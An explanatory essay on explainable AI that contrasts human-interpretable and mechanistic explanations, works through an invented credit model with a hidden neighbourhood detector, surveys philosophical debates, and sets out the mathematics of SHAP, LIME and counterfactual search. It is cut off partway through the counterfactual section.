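# Human-interpretable and mechanistic explanations of machine learning models, and what each is good for

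## Two ways to explain a model, and who asks for explanations

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that computes an output, such as a credit score, from input variables, such as a person's income and payment history. Developers choose the function's general form, but a training procedure sets its numerical parameters by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of past examples. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use such models to make or support decisions about people. Those people, and the organisations responsible for the models, often need to know why a model gave a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for answering that question.

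Complex models are hard to explain because of what happens between input and output. A neural network, the usual form of a complex model, computes a long series of intermediate values. Each unit combines numbers from earlier units, using weights learned in training, and passes on the result. Nobody gives these units a task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the trained network to something that grew. It points out that a researcher can read every parameter, record every intermediate value and repeat any run exactly, and still not know how the network performs its task. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly notes that people understand the training algorithm, but that, unlike in classical software, no human analysis of the problem shaped how the finished model combines its steps.

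Two kinds of explanation are meant to close this gap. A human-interpretable explanation is an account of a model or its output that a person without technical training can follow and use. One example is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the outcome, such as "With a higher income you would have got the loan." Another common method, feature attribution, divides a model's output among its input variables. SHAP and LIME are widely used tools for this, and a simple chart or sentence can present the result.

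A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts of a model carry which information and how they cause its output. Researchers test it by intervention, which means changing an internal part and observing the effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for such an explanation, which their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), summarizes. The explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities inside the network, follow a continuous causal chain, and yield predictions that a test could refute. The word "mechanistic" is also used more loosely. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings, ranging from causal claims about internal representations to any research on AI interpretability. The causal meaning is the one that matters for governance, because a part can correlate with something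 sensitive without influencing anyone's score.

An explanation is human-interpretable if its audience can understand it, and mechanistic if it describes the model's internals. A simple enough account of those internals can therefore be both, while a technical chart of attributions may be neither.

### A credit model with a neighbourhood detector

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. A lender uses a model that computes

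score = 0.1 × (income in thousands − 40) − 2 × missed payments − 3 × h

and approves a loan when the score is 0 or above. Income and missed payments are input variables. The last term, h, is an internal unit, and it depends on two further inputs that look harmless. Let p be 1 if the applicant's phone number has one of certain prefixes and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if certain shop codes appear in the applicant's card records. The unit computes h = max(0, p + s − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 in every other case. People with such a prefix live all over the city, and so do customers of those shops, but nearly everyone with both lives in one neighbourhood. The lender never gave the model an address. Training produced something close to one anyway.

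An applicant has an income of 45 (in thousands), one missed payment and h = 1. The score is 0.5 − 2 − 3 = −4.5, so the lender refuses. A counterfactual explanation holds everything else fixed and finds the income at which the score would reach 0. The income term would have to contribute 5 points, which requires an income of 90. The explanation "With an income of 90,000 you would have got the loan" is true and easy to follow. The mechanistic explanation, that a neighbourhood detector inside the model subtracted 3 points, is also true.

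| | h = 1 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at income 45, one missed payment | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Income needed with one missed payment | 90 | 60 |
| Income needed with no missed payment | 70 | 40 |

Someone with the same payment record and h = 0 would have needed only 60. The detector thus raises the income that each person in that neighbourhood needs by 30,000, and an applicant told only the figure of 90 cannot discover this. The mechanistic explanation is also incomplete, because it does not show whether the detector decided this case. The detector did not change the outcome, because with h = 0 the score would still have been −1.5, a refusal.

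The claim that h is a neighbourhood detector needs support. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Harding for saying that an internal pattern represents a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, and h predicts where an applicant lives. Second, the model must use that information, and setting h to 0 changes the applicant's score from −4.5 to −1.5. Third, it must be possible to make the pattern misrepresent the property. A person who lives elsewhere, with an income of 60 and one missed payment, scores exactly 0 and is approved. Forcing h to 1 makes the model treat this person as a resident, which lowers the score to −3 and turns the approval into a refusal. In a real network, the hard part is finding h among a very large number of units that may each do several things.

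Even a complete account of h would explain only the model, while people deal with systems in which the model is one component. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this among the limits of mechanistic work. For example, if loan officers routinely overrule the model's score to approve existing customers, the network's internals can't explain those approvals.

### Understandable, faithful, useful

Both accounts of the refusal are true, but an explanation can be false and its reader may not be able to tell, because being understandable, being faithful and being useful are separate properties that people often confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful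 explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. The credit model gives a milder example. "Without the missed payment you would have got the loan" is easy to understand and believe, but it is wrong, since the score would have been −2.5. A printout of every weight and intermediate value in a large network is perfectly faithful, but almost nobody can use it.

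Usefulness is harder to assess, because an explanation can help people for the wrong reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the model more often when they should, and their results improve even though the highlighted words played no part in the computation. Better results therefore aren't evidence that an explanation is faithful. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly doesn't work either, since anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites earlier studies of the converse failure, in which explanations that did not suit their readers led them to rely on a model inappropriately, even though the underlying evidence was technically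 correct.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, and it also has a weaker and a stronger form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. Suppose a second credit model replaced the first model's single unit that subtracts 3 with two identical units that each subtract 1.5. The two models would agree on every applicant. The figure of 90 would be correct for both, but the statement "a single unit subtracts 3" would be correct only for the first. A decision subject, the person a decision is about, has little reason to care about this difference, but a developer who wants to remove the detector has to know which of the two models they have.

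A faithful statement can still leave out what matters most. A March 2025 draft of a technical specification on explainability by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguishes a rationale from a justification (ISO/IEC, 2025). A rationale is the information on which a system based its decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whatever the system really took into account. Under the credit model's own rule, an income of 45 with one missed payment is sufficient for refusal, because no value of h could raise the score above −1.5. The lender could honestly cite those two facts without mentioning the neighbourhood.

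### Models that are transparent from the start

Some models are small enough to need no separate method of explanation. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, name linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and decision trees, which apply a short series of tests to the inputs. The ISO/IEC draft calls this property intrinsic interpretability and requires that a model hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A model with millions of parameters would usually not meet this definition, even if all of them were open to inspection. The draft uses a related term, simulatability, for a person's ability to apply the criteria mentally and arrive at the output.

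The credit model passes that test if the lender publishes it as a scorecard, with h written out as "subtract 3 points if the phone prefix is on list A and a shop code is on list B". That one page then gives both kinds of explanation, because an applicant can use it to work out the figure of 90 and to see which step makes it 90 instead of 60.

Jacovi and Goldberg insist that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody has checked it. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside language models that indicate how strongly the model draws on each word. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. The scorecard raises a different problem, because its rule about prefixes and shops is completely open but never mentions neighbourhood. A reader needs data on where applicants live to learn what the rule does in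 practice. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, argues more generally that a transparent model does not automatically meet the need of the person who receives it.

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, found that only about 7 per cent of recent papers on explaining language-processing models dealt with transparent models, which are designed to explain themselves. McDermid and colleagues observe that critical applications tend to use more complex models, so methods for explaining opaque ones are still in demand.

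Researchers and standards bodies disagree about what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two words as synonyms, as much of the literature does. The US standards institute NIST (2021) argued that they name distinct requirements, with explainability concerning the mechanism that led to an output and interpretability concerning a person's ability to make sense of that output in context. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, report nearly the reverse usage, in which interpretability is the grasp of a model's internal mechanics and explainability is the accessible account of its output. In their final specification, published in September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledged "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and used "explainability" as the umbrella term. A rule or contract that demands an "interpretable" model is therefore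 unclear unless it also states who must understand what.

### Who asks, and for what

Lists of the people who want explanations vary in length. Dhar and colleagues list four groups: developers, operators, validators and subjects. McDermid and colleagues list eight, including accident investigators, courts and insurers, and the ISO/IEC specification adds suppliers of data and computing platforms. For decisions about people, six groups matter most. Here, "provider" means whoever develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and "deployer" means whoever uses it.

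| Group | Questions about the credit model |
|---|---|
| Decision subjects (applicants) | Why did I not get the loan, and what would have changed that? |
| Deployers (the lender and its loan officers) | Can we rely on this score, and can we defend it? |
| Providers and their developers | Which part of the model causes an error, and how do we repair it? |
| Auditors | Does the model disadvantage a group, or rely on something it should not? |
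| Supervisors (public authorities that oversee a sector) | Does the lender keep to the rules as long as the model is in use? |
| Certifiers | Does the model meet each stated requirement before anyone uses it? |

The questions differ in scope and timing as well as in technical depth. McDermid and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the whole model, and also ask whether people need the explanation before, during or after the decision. A loan officer needs a local explanation immediately, while an applicant needs one afterwards. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) adds that operators and auditors may need evidence about the whole system, gathered over time, which a set of individual explanations does not automatically provide. The groups also overlap. A developer may temporarily act as an auditor, and *Beyond Expertise and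 Roles* (2021) suggests that lawyers, judges and activists may also want to challenge outputs that seem wrong or unfair.

Dhar and colleagues come close to assigning human-interpretable explanations to the public and mechanistic ones to engineers. They consider counterfactuals more intuitive and actionable for operators and subjects, and mechanistic methods most helpful to developers. They are less clear about auditors. They write that validators may need both kinds of explanation, but their table of methods lists only developers as the best audience for its two mechanistic techniques. They offer these pairings as starting points and did not test them on users.

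Publication patterns suggest something similar. Calderon and Reichart collected more than 14,000 papers, used a language model to select about 2,000 relevant ones, and had it label the method in each. Explanations of how internal components function were five times as common within natural language processing, the field that builds these models, as outside it. They infer that people who do not develop models care less about their internals, but they also attribute the difference to SHAP and LIME being available as convenient software packages. Their count covers academic papers up to 2024, not the work of auditors or supervisors, so it is weak evidence about what either group would find useful if the tools were equally easy to run.

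### Auditing, contestation and certification

Three activities turn these questions into governance. One is auditing, in which a system's maker or an outsider examines it for faults, bias or hidden behaviour. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) treats auditing as a search for undesirable properties through queries to the model, and examines whether explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. An auditor who varies one input of the credit model at a time may learn very little, because adding only the prefix or only the shop code does not change the score of an applicant who has neither. The auditor could instead examine the model's internals or compare approval rates between neighbourhoods. The comparison requires no explanation, and Calderon and Reichart accept that a regulator may sometimes need only such a comparison between two groups, but the auditor must have the addresses and suspect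 that they matter. A mechanistic explanation is most promising when the auditor does not know in advance what to look for.

Contestation is a decision subject's challenge to a past decision to have it revoked, while recourse is what the person can do to get a better decision in future. The figure of 90 serves recourse if the applicant can double their income. It gives almost no ground for a challenge, since it implies that the applicant simply earned too little. The detector would be a much better ground if it had changed the outcome, but the lender can reply that this applicant would have failed without it. The lender can't say this to an applicant from the same neighbourhood with one missed payment and an income of 75, who scores −1.5 but would have scored 1.5 with h at 0. The detector alone decides the outcome for all applicants with one missed payment and an income from 60 up to just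 under 90. A challenger therefore needs to know both that h exists and what the outcome would have been without it, which requires both a mechanistic finding and a counterfactual. Whether the law entitles anyone to either is a separate question.

Certification is a formal finding, usually before use, that a system meets stated requirements. McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers of conventional safety-critical software refine each requirement through every stage of development, then verify that the product meets it. Learned models are instead developed through repeated rounds of training and adjustment, and in 2021 the existing standards gave no basis for assuring them. Good test results do not provide that basis. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy was almost identical,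 at 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. A feature attribution method showed that ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance in the first network, while age and gender had more in the second. McDermid and colleagues argue that regulators should have this information when they decide which models to approve, and add that ignoring protected characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. The credit model illustrates this last point, since an attribution there would divide the detector's penalty between a phone prefix and a shop code and assign nothing to an address the model never received.

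Certification is also logically more demanding than the other two activities. A requirement such as "where applicants live must not affect the outcome" covers every applicant the model could be given. Finding h is enough to show that the model violates the requirement, but showing that the model meets it means ruling out that any part, alone or in combination with others, does what h does. A person can check this for a one-line scorecard. For large networks, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists verifying the absence of specific harmful mechanisms as an open question.

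## Philosophical arguments about what each kind of explanation is for

An explanation helps people only if it answers their question. Zednik (2019) built a framework on this idea in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. On this view, a system is opaque only relative to what a person knows. A bank clerk, an applicant and a developer each lack different knowledge of the same credit model, so Zednik prefers to speak of many black box problems.

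### Four questions about one model

Zednik separates these problems using three levels of analysis from David Marr, who devised them to explain how brains process information. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that computation suits its environment. The algorithmic level concerns how the system gets from input to output, and the implementational level concerns where in the hardware each step takes place. Zednik then matches these questions to the people involved with a loan model.

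| Level | Question | Answer for the credit model | Who mainly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute? | A score from income, missed payments, phone prefix and shop codes | Staff who enter the data |
| Computational | Why that score? | The facts about applicants and repayment that the score tracks | Decision subjects, loan officers, auditors and supervisors |
| Algorithmic | How does it compute the score? | It combines prefix and shop code into h and subtracts 3 × h | Developers |
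| Implementational | Where does this happen? | On particular machines and chips | Developers and hardware engineers |

In this scheme, most people outside the development team need explanations that refer to things in the world rather than to the model's internals. Zednik gives the example, probably apocryphal, of a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. It classified the photographs correctly, but the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud, so it was detecting the weather. A heat map, which is a feature attribution drawn on an image, would probably have highlighted the clouds, and an officer could have seen the problem without knowing anything about the network's internals. This works only when the highlighted parts resemble something a person recognises.

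Zednik is inconsistent about which questions auditors ask. In his main discussion they ask why-questions, such as whether a model links a foreign place of birth to high risk, but in his conclusion they ask how-questions, as developers do. The neighbourhood detector suggests why auditors are hard to assign to one kind of question. Whether the lender penalises a neighbourhood is a why-question, but an auditor with no reason to suspect this would first have to ask how the model combines prefix and shop code. Zednik's loan example also shows how hard it is to match questions to groups of people. He imagines a model that learns a category resembling "foolhardy" and puts a past victim of a Ponzi scheme into it. He presents the category as something developers would want to find, but the applicant has at least as strong an interest in knowing about it.

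### What counts as a mechanism

Answering a how-question requires describing a mechanism. Philosophers called the new mechanists developed an account of mechanisms, mainly for biology and neuroscience. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) and *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) apply that account to neural networks. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. In the credit model, the phenomenon is the extra 30,000 of income that residents of one neighbourhood need. The parts are the two inputs, the unit h and the final sum. Their activities are adding, cutting off at zero and subtracting. The organisation matters because the same parts connected differently might penalise everyone with the prefix.

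Researchers look for mechanisms by decomposition, which splits a task into sub-tasks, and localisation, which assigns each sub-task to a part of the system. Sometimes they also use recomposition, which rebuilds the system from their description. Both papers use the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how it detects curves and found that early neurons respond to simple edge patterns, later neurons combine these into lines and early curves, and even later neurons combine those into curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand to match this description, and it responded much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that a wrong description would probably have failed.

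Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the new mechanist account does not apply to neural networks, because it describes physical parts and activities, and a neural network is a mathematical object. He considers talk of neurons sending signals a mere analogy. The computer that runs the network is physical, but he sees no way to match its electrical events to the network's operations. Rabiza partly agrees. He calls a description of a network a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out physical detail but still shows what each component contributes to the computation. This dispute matters little for auditing, because setting h to 0 has the same effect on any computer that runs the model correctly.

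Another of Páez's arguments matters more in practice. Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce equally accurate predictions, so he concludes that nobody can verify which setting produced a given output, and therefore that nobody can give a true explanation of it. This is right about outsiders who see only inputs and outputs, but wrong about the provider, who can read the actual setting from a file. Outsiders can do the same only if the provider gives them access. Kästner and Crook count the provider's complete access among their reasons for expecting more success with networks than neuroscientists have had with brains.

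Access to a model's internals does not settle what the findings mean. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the inference from observations inside a model to a mechanistic explanation as a separate problem and propose five principles for it. They add that only evidence from outside mechanistic interpretability can establish what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world. An intervention on h proves that the detector lowers scores, but if the lender defended the penalty as a fair estimate of risk, it would also have to show that residents repay their loans less often.

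### Does safety require knowledge of the whole?

Kästner and Crook argue that people need mechanistic explanations to make AI systems safe. They describe most explainability research as "divide and conquer", matching a method to each audience and context. They accept this strategy for many purposes, and say that counterfactual explanations help people act on decisions about them. But safety depends on how a system will behave with inputs that nobody has tried, and these are usually too numerous to test. Attributions and counterfactuals highlight what mattered in particular cases, but even a large collection of them does not show how the model's parts work together, so they cannot support predictions about new situations. Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires a "holistic" account that captures the model's entire functional structure. A chart of how income affects scores on average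 is global, but it is not holistic because it does not capture that structure.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and that highlighting the label as important would not have explained why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers looking inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made it easy to explain the error and to predict that other labels would cause similar ones. An airport weapons scanner could have the same weakness.

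The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw, because the explanation concerned one type of neuron and not CLIP as a whole. The work on curves is also partial. It covered about 50,000 parameters, or about 1 per cent of the 5 to 6 million that Rabiza gives for InceptionV1, a network that is tiny by current standards. Kästner and Crook reply to worries about size by saying that researchers need not explain every parameter to gain important benefits. That is plausible for repairing a known fault, but less reassuring about unknown faults, because unexpected behaviour may come from parts of the network that researchers have not explained.

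They also argue that if people lack concepts for what a network has learned, scientists can invent them, as they have in biology. They say only research can establish how far networks divide neatly into parts. Even if such research is too slow to keep up with every new model, they reply, findings may carry over from one model to another, and a requirement that takes time to meet could give democratic institutions time to react. Rabiza is less confident, because he thinks each component's behaviour may depend so heavily on the others that small, local mechanisms are the most anyone can hope to find.

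All of this depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise (handle cases beyond their training data). They argue that mechanistic research is hopeless if the conjecture is false. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists a similar idea among the working assumptions that many researchers hold informally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want philosophers to help examine such assumptions as the field gains influence. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only how networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, both of which would worry a certifier.

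### The right level for regulation

In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, Bryson argues that regulators don't need to know what every weight in a neural network does. She was responding to the physicist Steve Hsu, who had suggested on a conference panel that deep explanation of neural networks is impossible because nobody has that knowledge. Bryson replied that such an explanation would be useless anyway. She compared it to auditing a bank, where auditors ask for the accounts and not for a map of the employees' synapses, and to setting a table, which people can do without thinking about its molecules.

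Above all, she wants providers to keep good records of what people did in building and releasing a system, because the law can hold only humans accountable. Most commercial systems should also let investigators vary the inputs and see when a decision changes, or keep logs of inputs and outputs. Providers may decide whether to use a more readable model or fit a simpler model to a complex one, as long as they are liable for the results.

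Her objection is sound for individual weights, and Zednik agrees that these rarely explain anything. But mechanistic researchers mostly look for larger units, and "a neighbourhood detector subtracts 3 points" describes one of those rather than a synapse. The comparison with a bank also fails in one important respect, because accounts list transactions that somebody chose to record, whereas nobody recorded h because nobody designed it. The lender's files would truthfully show that the model never received an address, but they would not mention h.

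Varying the inputs would be more likely to expose the detector. If the model had 40 yes-or-no inputs, an auditor would have only 780 pairs to test, and one of them would be the prefix and the shop code. But if a hidden rule depended on ten inputs, there would be about 850 million sets of ten to test. Liability gives providers a reason to look inside their models, but that reason is weak when the people harmed cannot detect the harm.

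### Meaning and successful use

A correct account of a mechanism can still leave its reader unsure what to do. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a NIST report, draws on experimental psychology to distinguish an explanation of how an output came about from an interpretation of what it means. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. When a car's engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. According to Broniatowski, people mentally represent both the details and the gist at once but rely on the simple gist when they decide, and they differ in how well they can extract a gist from technical detail.

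His "explanation" is close to a mechanistic explanation, but a human-interpretable explanation does not always contain an "interpretation" in his sense. For example, an applicant who is given the figure of 90,000 still has to work out that this lender is probably out of reach for years. The difference matters more when an applicant wants to contest a decision. "A unit subtracts 3 points" describes a process, and "this lender marks down people from your neighbourhood" is what that process means to the applicant. The applicant needs the second statement to recognise a possible injustice, and the first provides the evidence for it.

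Broniatowski makes a similar point about software that sorts job applicants. One can explain why the software rejected an applicant by citing the reference candidates that the algorithm picked out in training, but whether the software is good depends on its purpose. Software that sorts people by age or race when it should sort them by merit is a poor classifier, even if the explanation is exact.

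Páez would drop the word "explanation" and ask instead whether people understand a model. He defines understanding by what people can do with the model, such as predict its output in new cases, work out what would have happened under other conditions, repair it or even game it. One advantage of this definition is that anyone can test for these abilities. He recommends surrogate models, which are small, readable models that imitate a large one and need only be "true enough" for their purpose. He thinks less of counterfactual explanations of single decisions, because people learn from them how to change an output but not why it changes.

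"True enough" can hide a lot, though. Suppose the lender publishes a surrogate that omits the detector:

score = 0.1 × (income in thousands − 40) − 2 × missed payments

If h is 1 for one applicant in fifty, this formula gives the right decision for at least 98 per cent of applicants, and a loan officer could use it very successfully. It fails for exactly the applicants who are rejected solely because of the detector. Páez accepts that the context determines how much causal detail a surrogate needs, so he could insist that one meant for a discrimination audit include h, but whoever builds it must already know that h exists.

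### Does anyone have to understand a mechanistic explanation?

If understanding is a matter of successful use, an explanation can be good or bad only for somebody who uses it. This holds even when the explanation describes something that happens whether or not anyone knows about it, such as the detector subtracting its 3 points. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities inside the network, as one of four conditions, but they also hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. A person who wants to guarantee the behaviour of a critical system needs a more precise account than one who only wants to steer it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast mechanistic explanations with "epistemic" ones, which may use convenient fictions to make behaviour easier to grasp.

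The person who understands a model need not be the applicant it scores. Kästner and Crook point out that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. Zednik suggests that courts could rely on expert witnesses to protect people who cannot understand the relevant facts themselves. He adds that the experts may not need familiar words for everything they find, since a mathematical description can be enough for prediction and intervention. For example, a developer could remove a unit that lowers one group's scores without having a name for what the unit detects.

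Anyone who relies on experts has to decide which expert to believe. A witness for the lender could truthfully describe a refusal in which the detector made no difference, and leave out the applicants for whom it was decisive. Experts may also disagree about the mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* cites a case from 2024 in which researchers arrived at two apparently valid mechanistic explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rival explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science, and find that current methods often neglect several of these criteria, including simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings. Experts' tools also rest on assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, which are commonly used to extract internal features, assume that only a few features are active at a time. A court or supervisor that hears two experts would therefore need to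 know what each assumed as well as what each found.

### Lay knowledge and faithfulness

An explanation can be simple enough for laypeople without being less faithful to the model than a technical one. The figure of 90,000, which concerns one applicant, is both simple and exactly right, while the surrogate formula looks more technical and is wrong about some of the people it covers. Páez quotes an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that seems to conflict with this. Rudin argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. But her argument applies only to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model.

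An explanation can leave out detail and still be accurate. Rabiza relies on this when he observes that mechanisms have levels, so developers could receive a detailed description and applicants an outline of the same mechanism. He admits obstacles to this, since some of what networks learn may not correspond to any human concept, and even an outline may require some technical background. He calls for studies with actual users to find out how well the idea works.

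In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh and colleagues argue that dividing people into laypeople and experts is too crude, and they distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge consists of theories, instrumental knowledge comes from practice with tools, and personal knowledge comes from lived experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social setting. The credit model's developer may know a great deal about machine learning but see only a phone prefix and some shop codes in h, while a resident who has never heard of a neural network might recognise the neighbourhood at once. A historian of housing would bring formal knowledge of the social setting, including redlining, the American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, which is one of the paper's examples. Working out what an internal feature stands for may require all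 three people.

Suresh and colleagues also object to deriving people's needs from their roles, which is Zednik's approach. The "consumers" of a medical model include doctors and patients, and an auditor may want as much detail as a developer. They therefore describe needs separately from roles, as long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. They applied this vocabulary to 58 papers and could consistently describe the people and needs in all of them. This is evidence that the vocabulary fits the literature, but not that it leads to better explanations.

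Separating goals from roles is still useful for contestation, because a decision subject's goal can change while their role stays the same. A loan applicant may at first want only recourse, then decide to contest the decision after learning that a colleague with the same income and payment record got the loan.

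## What can be proved about explanations of single decisions

The figure of 90,000 came from solving the credit model's formula by hand. A lender with a larger model would need software. The best-known methods are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search, which all treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs, regardless of what its internal parts represent. Because each method is a precise procedure, mathematicians can prove what a recipient can validly conclude from its results.

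### Shapley values

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the input variables, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and switches the input variables, one at a time, to the real applicant's values. The change in score from each switch can depend on the order, so the calculation averages each variable's change over every possible order.

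Suppose a reference applicant has an income of 50, no missed payments and neither the phone prefix nor the shop codes, and scores 1.0. The refused applicant scores −4.5, which leaves −5.5 points to divide among the four variables. There are 24 orders in which to switch these variables from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's. In every order, income contributes 0.1 × (45 − 50) = −0.5 and the missed payment contributes −2. The prefix contributes 0 in the 12 orders where it comes before the shop codes, because h stays at 0, and −3 in the 12 where it comes after them. Its average contribution is therefore −1.5, and the same reasoning gives −1.5 for the shop codes.

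| Input variable | Reference applicant | Refused applicant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 50 | 45 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Phone prefix | no | yes | −1.5 |
| Shop codes | no | yes | −1.5 |
| Score | 1.0 | −4.5 | −5.5 in total |

The general formula for variable i among n variables is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other variables. v(S) is the score when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. For the prefix, four sets contain the shop codes. Their weights are 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24, which add up to one half, so the prefix gets half of −3, or −1.5.

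In practice, SHAP averages over many people in the data instead of using one reference applicant. It usually estimates the result from a sample, because the number of sets of variables doubles with each added variable. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution has three properties they considered desirable. The values add up to the output, an absent variable gets zero, and a variable's value does not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

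The total in the table is right, but the table doesn't show the neighbourhood detector. The detector's 3-point penalty, the largest single effect on the score, is split between the prefix and the shop codes, and each share ranks below the missed payment. The contributions are also a poor guide to how the score would change if an input changed. An applicant who sees −1.5 beside the shop codes might expect to gain 1.5 points by shopping elsewhere, but would gain 3, because the change would switch the detector off. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and recommends attributing to groups. As a group, the prefix and shop codes would receive −3, the detector's full effect.

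### Local approximation with LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the complex one in the region around a single case. The software generates many variants of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the applicant. It then chooses the simple model g that minimises

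L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of g and those of the original model f, π is the weighting, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The simple model is usually a linear formula with a fixed maximum number of variables. A width parameter determines how quickly the weights fall as variants become less like the applicant.

That parameter matters a great deal for the credit model. A linear formula has to give the prefix and the shop codes a fixed number of points each, so it cannot express a penalty that applies only when both are present. If all four combinations of the two count equally, the best-fitting formula gives each item −1.5. If a combination that differs from the applicant's in one item counts half as much as the applicant's own, and one that differs in both counts a quarter as much, each item gets −2. As the weight concentrates on the applicant's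 own record, both values approach −3. This is the correct effect of changing one item, but adding the two values counts the penalty twice.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case in question. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the generated variants and reporting the result to the user. A lender that followed this advice would at least warn the applicant that the two figures are approximate.

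### The search for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the question "what would have had to be different?" into an optimisation problem. For a person with data x, the search looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the person's real data. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all the variables, each divided by the variable's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. A given change in income therefore counts for less where incomes vary widely.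 This sum also favours solutions that alter only a few variables, which are easier to communicate.

How the lender chooses to measure distance determines what the applicant is told. The suggested formula doesn't work for the prefix, because most applicants lack it and its median absolute deviation is therefore zero. The lender has to decide how much distance a change in the prefix adds. The table compares two options, both of which count 10,000 of income as a distance of 1.

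| Change that leads to approval | Distance if every other change counts 1 | Distance if a missed payment counts 3 and the prefix or shop codes count 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Income of 70, no missed payment | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Income of 60, no such shop codes | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| No missed payment, no such shop codes | 2 | 8 |

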